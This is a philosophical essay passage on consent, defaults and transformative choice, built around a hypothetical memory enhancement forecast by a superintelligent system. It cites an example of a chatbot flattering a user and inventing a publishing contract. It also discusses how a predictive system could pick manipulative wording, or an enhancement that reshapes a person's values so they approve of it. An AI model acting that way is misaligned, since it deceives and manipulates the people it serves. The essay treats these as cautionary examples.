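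The experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues is closer to Mara's case because the alternative to choosing was an algorithm. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two shapes, either to win £10 or to avoid losing it. The results were random, so they were right half the time. They could also pay an algorithm to choose for them, and they knew its success rate and fee. Delegating had the higher expected value in half the trials, but people delegated in only about 29 percent. They kept the choice in nearly half the trials where delegating would have paid better, and delegated in only 5 percent of those where it wouldn't. On average this cost them about 70 pence per choice. Their opinion of their own ability did not explain their reluctance to delegate, and they seemed to know they were giving up money.

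These results let us add the value of deciding to the earlier rule for weighing losses. In that example, asking Mara was a loss of 1, wrongly leaving her memory alone was a loss of 4, and an unwanted operation was a loss of 100. If being able to decide is worth more than 1 to her, asking is better than enhancing her by default even when the forecast is perfect. The experiments suggest that people will give up roughly a tenth of what is at stake to decide for themselves. A tenth of 100 is 10, which is enough to justify asking, but a tenth of 4 is only 0.4. We can't tell from bets on quiz questions which figure to use, or whether people would give up the same share when the stake is their own memory.

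A price also measures only how much people want control, and they may want too much of it. Sunstein cites evidence that people sometimes value choice so highly that they end up worse off. Others would pay to avoid choosing. Mara may also object that the decision belongs to her, a concern Enoch calls sovereignty. A low price would not resolve that objection, because people can have the right to make a decision even if they care little about it.

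### Choosing not to choose

In all three experiments, participants decided for themselves whether to give up control. Sunstein argues that this decision deserves as much respect as any other. People often have good reasons for not wanting to choose. They may lack information, distrust their own judgment, find the question painful, or be busy. If someone hires an adviser to manage her savings, a government that insisted she pick her own investments would be overriding her decision to delegate because it thought choosing was good for her. Sunstein calls this choice-requiring paternalism. It may sometimes be justified, for instance where people need to learn.

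Anyone who defends active choice in the name of autonomy faces a serious problem. If autonomy means running one's own life, it should include deciding which parts of it to hand over. Attention is also limited, so a woman who lets software choose her route, groceries and phone settings may have more time to think about her career or her children, and could well be more in control of her life than someone who chooses everything personally.

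Sunstein favors "simplified active choosing," in which people can choose for themselves or rely on a default. Mara's form could have three boxes, for yes, no, and "let the system decide." If she understood the third box and ticked it, the provider would have a good answer to most of the objections above. She would have chosen to let the system decide, and could take responsibility for that choice. She would still not have decided whether she wanted the enhancement, which is a reason to make sure she could change her mind before the operation.

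But Mara hasn't ticked anything. In a footnote, Sunstein distinguishes choosing not to choose, which means choosing someone else to decide for you, from not choosing, which may result from procrastination or a wish to keep your options open. Mara may be putting off the decision, or she may be unwilling but not have said so. Either way, she hasn't appointed the provider to decide for her, so the strongest part of Sunstein's argument, that we should respect people's choice to delegate, doesn't apply to her.

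Sunstein also says that when people have made no explicit choice, it can be reasonable to infer that they would prefer not to choose and would say so if asked. This extends the argument to people who never delegated, but it requires another prediction. The system's 0.95 is the probability that Mara would accept the enhancement. The probability that she would want someone else to decide is separate and could be very low. Even if it were high, the provider would again be relying on hypothetical consent, this time to the delegation.

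Such inferences can easily go wrong. Most people in Sunstein's surveys rejected predictive shopping, but Harvard students overwhelmingly approved of it. Sunstein suggested that the students might be more comfortable with technology or less interested in shopping. Doerfler's explanation is that students with money don't have to worry about when a $20 charge will reach their account. If so, people who are short of money may be the most burdened by everyday choices and still have good reason to keep making them.

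Mara's provider isn't being paternalistic if it asks her and then waits, because nobody is forcing her to answer. She can ignore the question indefinitely and keep the memory she has. Sunstein could reply that leaving her memory alone is also a default, and that some default is unavoidable. Koralus objects to such arguments on the grounds that a government, unless it is totalitarian, has to distinguish between doing something to people and leaving them alone. Surely a surgeon has to make the same distinction. The argument about attention also favors asking Mara, since a permanent change to her memory is the kind of decision people might save their attention for.

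## Enhancements that change what the person values

The arguments so far have mostly relied on Mara having the same values before and after the operation. An enhancement could change those values, and she might then judge it by different standards from the ones she has now.

L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, made this problem prominent in the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if people learn something from it that they could not have learned otherwise, such as what being a parent is like. It is personally transformative if it changes their core values. The outcome of a transformative choice changes what the chooser knows or values in ways they cannot fully foresee. The closest existing parallel to Mara's case may be surgery that gives someone a new sense, such as hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*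 includes this example.

A modest gain in recall, such as finding her keys more often, probably would not change what Mara cares about. She also knows roughly what it would be like, because her memory is already better on some days than others. But she has no experience to help her imagine a memory that kept every conversation word for word, and having one could alter her attachment to languages. If part of what she loves is the slow work of learning a language, she may lose interest once she can memorize a dictionary in a week.

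Small changes can also add up to a transformation. The encyclopedia's example is love. The first smile, coffee or dinner doesn't transform anyone, but the couple could not have imagined at the start what their bond would be like decades later. A provider that sold Mara a slightly better memory every year might transform her without ever offering her a transformative choice.

Paul argues that people cannot make transformative choices rationally in the ordinary way because, according to the summary in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they do not know what the experience will be like and it will change how they value things. Some philosophers reply that testimony from people who have had the experience can be enough for a rational choice. Mara could ask her two enhanced colleagues, though they would be judging the operation by values it may have given them.

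A superintelligent system could give Mara a better idea of what to expect than the colleagues could, because it could predict how she herself would feel. But because the operation would change her values, she would still have to decide how much the judgments of her possible future selves should count now, even if she knew exactly what each of them would think of the operation.

### Opting, converting and drifting

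In *Opting*, an essay from the 1980s, the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit uses the title word for big personal decisions with four features. The decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and desires. It is irrevocable, or nearly so. The person knows both things and believes they have a real choice. Afterward, the rejected option stays with them, and they may measure the success of their life against it. One example is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved.

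Someone who converts also knows that their life is about to change, but feels there is no other way, and typically comes to see their old life as wrong. Someone who drifts makes a series of decisions that each seem small. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study of lawbreakers who became career criminals step by step, without ever deciding to.

Suppose the provider enhances Mara because she did nothing. If she never saw the letter, none of the three terms fits. Ullmann-Margalit excludes turning points that come from outside, such as an accident or a military draft, and the enhancement would be one of these. If Mara read the letter and deliberately let the date pass because she wanted the operation, she opted, and her silence was her way of accepting.

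If Mara read the letter and kept putting off the decision, she came closest to drifting. Each evening she decided to leave it until the next day, and together those small decisions gave her a different mind. An ordinary drifter doesn't realize that anything important is at stake, whereas a clear letter would have told Mara. But Ullmann-Margalit suspects that some drifters deceive themselves by ignoring whatever would reveal how big the decision is, as Mara could have done by never reading past the first paragraph.

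A forecast could also produce something like conversion. If Mara hears that a superintelligence is certain she will accept, she may feel that the decision has already been made. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people who find a big decision hard to face sometimes arrange for one option to seem inevitable. An authoritative forecast would make this easy to do.

Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking such a decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. Mara's provider could offer a version that wore off after a month. She would learn something about what it was like, although she would have to recall it with her ordinary memory. But if the month changed her values, she would decide at the end of it by different standards from those she held when she agreed to the trial.

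Ji (2026) applies these ideas to AI, arguing in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that AI systems can preserve the appearance of choice while moving people into conversion or drift. In the opening example, a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time spent months talking to a chatbot. It praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and named a place to meet the agent. When nobody came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

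This example shows a chatbot inventing a contract, and we don't need a theory of opting to see why that is bad. Ji's other example is more relevant. A student chooses computer science because AI seems to make it valuable, while AI is also reorganizing the entry-level jobs the student hopes to get. Nobody has lied, but the path looks more settled than it is. A default enhancement could mislead Mara in the same way. The letter would contain two options, a date and a telephone number, so an observer might say that she had chosen, even if she had never considered what the operation would do to her.

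Ji describes conversion as coercion, whereas Ullmann-Margalit requires only that the convert feel there is no alternative. Ullmann-Margalit's account fits Mara's case better because nobody is forcing her.

Two of Ji's three demands on AI systems apply directly to the provider. "Existential honesty" would require it to admit that the probability that she would accept the enhancement does not establish what living with it will mean to her. "Counterfactual reparation" would require it to keep alternatives open and to help people return to them if the recommended option turns out badly. A provider cannot do this after a permanent operation, which is another reason to offer a temporary version first.

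### When a nudge changes the judge

Thaler and Sunstein usually answer worries about nudges by saying that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves." To apply this test, a choice architect asks whether people would be glad of the nudge afterward if they were well informed and free of bias.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, argues that in most cases it is easy to test whether a default or other nudge leaves people better off by their own judgment. A professor who has long meant to join the pension plan is glad when the university enrolls her. A smoker who wants to stop is glad of the frightening pictures on the packet. But Sunstein also describes a woman whose default is a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and who likes it and doesn't want to switch. She would have liked an expensive plan with generous coverage just as much if that had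 been her default. Both defaults pass the test, so it can't determine which one the choice architect should set.

Transformative experiences make the problem worse, because the nudge can reverse a preference the person already had. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) calls one such case Happy Parent. Someone prefers a childless life full of friends and volunteering. The government nudges them into adopting, they come to love the child, and they now prefer being a parent. They are sincerely glad of the nudge, so it passes by their own judgment, but only because it changed the values they judge it by. In an earlier version, from *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021), the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and the parent is still glad after learning about these methods.

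Sunstein recognizes the danger and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He still considers the test useful because it rules out nudges whose results people dislike. That offers some protection in a cafeteria but much less in Mara's case, because a system that could predict the effects of many enhancements could select one that would leave her pleased with whatever it had done.

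Asking people what kind of person they want to be does not solve the problem either, because, as Pettigrew points out, people's preferences about their own preferences often change along with the preferences themselves. In a note to her later essay, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring, and was happy. He had not wanted to have a boring parent's preferences, but he approved of them once he had them.

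Another possible fix is to ask people whether they are glad that somebody nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the result. Someone who wants to shape their own life might say no to the first question. Mara might too, if she still cared about shaping her own life after the operation.

### Asking before and after

A natural improvement is to require the person's approval both before and after the nudge. This requirement blocks the nudge in Happy Parent, since the person would have objected beforehand. Pettigrew shows that the requirement fails in another case, Unhappy Parent, and uses illustrative numbers in both cases to represent how much the person values each life.

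| Case and time | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both cases, someone who does not adopt keeps their original values. The unhappy parent slightly prefers adopting at the start. Parenthood then makes them value every life less, but they still prefer the one with the child. They would therefore approve of the nudge both before and after adopting. Yet they value the life they end up with at 12. If they had not adopted, they would have continued to value their life at 120, with a slight regret about not adopting.

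Neither answer accounts for this, because each compares the options at a single time. Pettigrew instead treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of the group. For each possible life, the chooser weights the value that each self in that life would give it, then adds up the results. A nudge is legitimate if these combined values favor it both before and after the nudge.

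For simplicity, Pettigrew includes only the present self and one future self, and gives the present self three times as much weight. For the happy parent, adopting then scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and not adopting scores 12. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and not adopting scores 120. The method therefore blocks the nudge in Unhappy Parent, as it should, but permits it in Happy Parent, the case that made the original test look wrong. With these numbers, blocking the nudge in Happy Parent would require giving the present self about 97 percent of the weight.

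Mara's case could be much closer. Suppose she now values life with her present memory at 60 and life with the enhancement at 50, so she would refuse. After the operation she would value her enhanced life at 90, but if she kept her memory she would still value that life at 60. If she weights her present self three to one over her future self, the enhancement scores ¾ × 50 + ¼ × 90 = 60, which ties with keeping her memory. The enhancement would win only if her future self had more than a quarter of the weight.

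The weights therefore determine the result, and Pettigrew lets the person choose most of them. Mara should give each of her selves some weight, unless one has values she finds morally abhorrent, and she may give less weight to a self she barely recognizes. Without this safeguard, the method would reward extreme changes. If an enhancement made her value her new life at 10,000, that score would outweigh almost any objection she has today. The same problem arises in the example of Bob, whom a system converted to conspiracy theories so that he would score them highly.

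Many people have never set such weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the weights they would set, both before and after the nudge, would favor it. A government that shaped people's goals without this evidence would be abusing its power, much as if it put party propaganda in schools. Pettigrew accepts that the evidence will almost certainly be statistical, but does not think this denies anyone's freedom. If nearly everyone chooses an hour of pleasure over an hour of pain, we can expect the next person to do the same without treating them as unfree.

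Pettigrew concludes that the test is hard to pass because the knowledge it requires is hard to get. A superintelligent system might get that knowledge more easily, so the test might restrain such a system less than it restrains a government. But Pettigrew is asking when it is legitimate to influence a choice that someone then makes. Passing the test could justify a provider in describing the enhancement warmly to Mara, but not in treating her silence as permission. And if nothing about her yet determines how much weight she would give her future self, there is no answer for the system to discover until she works one out.

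Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude more modestly that the original test is indeterminate for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. If Mara would be equally glad to have a perfect memory or to have kept her own, predicting both reactions perfectly would give the provider no reason to prefer either default. Paul and Sunstein think asking directly which life would be better for the person might settle the matter. But there are serious doubts about whether such different lives share a common measure, which Pettigrew's numbers require.

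### Whether a refusal is only status quo bias

Suppose instead that the system predicts Mara would refuse. One might doubt that her refusal deserves much respect, because people often prefer whatever they already have. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from this bias.

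One study asked two groups of Californians, one with reliable electricity and one with a cheaper, less reliable service, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the other group's service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and only 5.8 percent chose the reliable kind. Bias toward the status quo is a plausible explanation, since few people would keep an unreliable service for sentimental reasons, but customers may also have adapted to the service they had, for instance by buying candles.

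Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias. It applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad overall. If they think decreasing it would be bad too, they are claiming that the present level is better than any level near it. Few levels can have this property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did, and the person needs to explain why it does. Without an explanation, there is reason to suspect the bias.

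"The Reversal Test" discusses four possible reasons to keep human intelligence at its current level. Evolution may already have found the best level, the transition costs may be too high, the risks may outweigh the gains, or the change may turn someone into a different person. The paper finds none of these sufficient. For example, modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna, and a society bears the transition costs once but keeps the benefits.

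Some of these explanations are stronger when Mara gives them. She would bear the whole burden of the transition herself, awake on an operating table. She can also name a specific risk, that a better memory might keep bringing back the quarrel with her sister.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to separate objections to a change from objections to its result. They imagine that a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and people take a permanent enhancement that exactly cancels the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. If so, Bostrom and Ord argue, the higher level of intelligence must be better, and people should have welcomed it in the first place.

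A friend could ask Mara a similar question. Suppose an illness had weakened her memory, an implant had made up the loss, and the illness then cleared up, leaving her memory better than it was before the illness. Would she ask a doctor to weaken it? If not, she probably objects to the surgery and not to the better memory. This would be useful for her to know, but it would not show that she was wrong to refuse, because the actual offer includes the surgery.

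The reversal test has other limits when the question is about one person's life. People fit their lives to the abilities they have. Mara has chosen her work, her friends and her ways of learning with her present memory, so it would not be surprising if that memory suited her life better than a slightly different one. Some philosophers also deny that preferring what already exists has to be a bias. G. A. Cohen defended keeping a valuable thing even when one could replace it with something somewhat better, and someone can feel this way about their own mind.

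Bostrom and Ord recognize some limits of their test. It is meant for moral judgments about consequences, which they distinguish from what people happen to like. In one experiment they describe, about 90 percent of students kept whichever gift they had received, a mug or a chocolate bar, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may simply have grown fond of it. They also note that the test is less decisive when a change is very large, and that a radical enhancement might replace the person who existed before, so the test suits transformative enhancements least.

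A system might correctly predict that Mara would refuse the enhancement now but also refuse to give it up once she had it. Status quo bias would explain this, but so would a reasonable fondness for the mind she has at the time, or a change in her values. Since all three explanations fit, the prediction cannot show that her refusal is an error, but it is a good reason to ask her the reversal question, which she can answer or ignore.

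### Four ways to use a perfect prediction

Suppose that the system always predicts correctly. It predicts that Mara would accept a permanent, transformative enhancement if asked, and that she would be glad of it afterward. The provider could use this prediction in at least four ways.

The provider could enhance Mara without asking her. She would get the memory she would have accepted, without facing her dread or spending an evening on the decision. But she would lose the final say over her own mind, and the biggest change in her life would happen without her choosing it. Her later gladness would be weak support for the decision, since it would come from a mind the provider had altered. And if the system's designers had chosen the wrong target of prediction, or someone had tampered with the system, no patient could reveal the problem by refusing.

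The provider could instead enhance Mara unless she objected. This would give her a veto, provided that she knew about it. The most obvious danger is enhancing people who would refuse if asked but fail to object. A perfect system would identify them in advance, and an honest provider would leave them alone. The default would then apply only to people who, like Mara, would accept if asked. Some of them would let the date pass deliberately, but the rest would drift into new values without ever deciding that they wanted them. This may be acceptable for a small, reversible change, where the default saves everyone time. With a transformative enhancement, the default lets Mara avoid facing what is at stake, whereas opting requires her to face it.

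Leaving her as she is and sending her an offer would let her choose either future. She could reply tonight or in five years, and the system could still help by identifying the facts she would most want to know. The drawback is that she might delay or never reply. If she never replied, she would live without an enhancement she would have been glad to have, and the provider would know she was missing it. That would be a real loss, though she could end it at any time by answering.

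The wording of the offer also gives the provider some hidden control. A system that can predict Mara's reply to every wording can find one that would lead her to accept, even if she would refuse under most of the others. Its forecast would be perfectly accurate, partly because it had chosen the wording to get that reply. An honest provider would have to settle on a fair description before using the system to predict her reply.

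Finally, the provider could ask Mara directly, at an appointment where someone explained the operation and waited for her answer, and share the forecast only if she wanted it. This takes the most time and makes her confront her dread. She might also refuse on a bad day and miss something she would have valued. If only mistakes and her time mattered, a perfect system would make the appointment wasteful. But the appointment gives her the best chance to opt in Ullmann-Margalit's full sense, because she would know what was at stake and have a genuine choice. If she accepted, she would also have faced the dread she is ashamed of.

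Whether the provider should keep a forecast private depends on what it predicts. A prediction of Mara's answer contains no information about the operation, and hearing it could change what she says. A prediction of how she will judge her life in ten years is more like information about a side effect. A surgeon who knew that a patient would bitterly regret an operation would be wrong to hide that. The provider could tell every customer, in the same words, that both forecasts exist and that they may ask for either. If it mentioned the long-term forecast only to people predicted to regret the operation, they could guess the prediction.

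Mara may prefer not to hear how things turn out. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul writes that part of living authentically is finding out how it feels to make one's own choices and deal with what follows. On this view, people can value finding out who they become, even when the result is hard. A forecast would spoil some of that for Mara. If she were enhanced without being asked, she would still discover what it is like to live with the result, but not what it is like to choose it.

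### When the system predicts a refusal

If the system instead correctly predicts that Mara would refuse, the predicted-choice default is to leave her memory alone, which violates no right of hers. The provider might go further and not send her an offer. This would save the cost of the appointment and spare her an upsetting letter about surgery.

Mara would have the same memory as if she had declined the offer, but she would not know there had been anything to decline. That could matter to her, because someone who considers a perfect memory and keeps her own has decided what kind of mind she wants, and may value her memory more for having chosen it. Without an offer, nobody would ask her the reversal question either, so she would have no occasion to notice if her refusal would have come from status quo bias.

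The prediction also holds only under certain conditions. The system may correctly predict that she would refuse the operation as described to her this year, but she might accept after another decade of falling behind her colleagues, or after a long talk with one of them. A perfect system would predict the change, but a good but imperfect one that had stopped sending her offers would get no new answers from her to learn from. If other providers used similar systems, she might not get an offer from any of them, like the job applicant in Véliz's example whom no employer will interview.

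Mara would probably find out anyway, because two of her colleagues have had the operation, but people without such colleagues would not. Ji worries most about people with few trusted sources of advice and little room for error, who can end up planning their future mainly around a single recommendation. They would find a missing offer harder to notice than a bad recommendation, because they would have nothing to question.

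The provider could avoid most of this by sending everyone a short notice that the enhancement exists, with a box to tick to decline further offers. If Mara ticked the box, she would have chosen not to hear about it again. If she threw the notice away, she would keep her memory and could still ask about the enhancement later.
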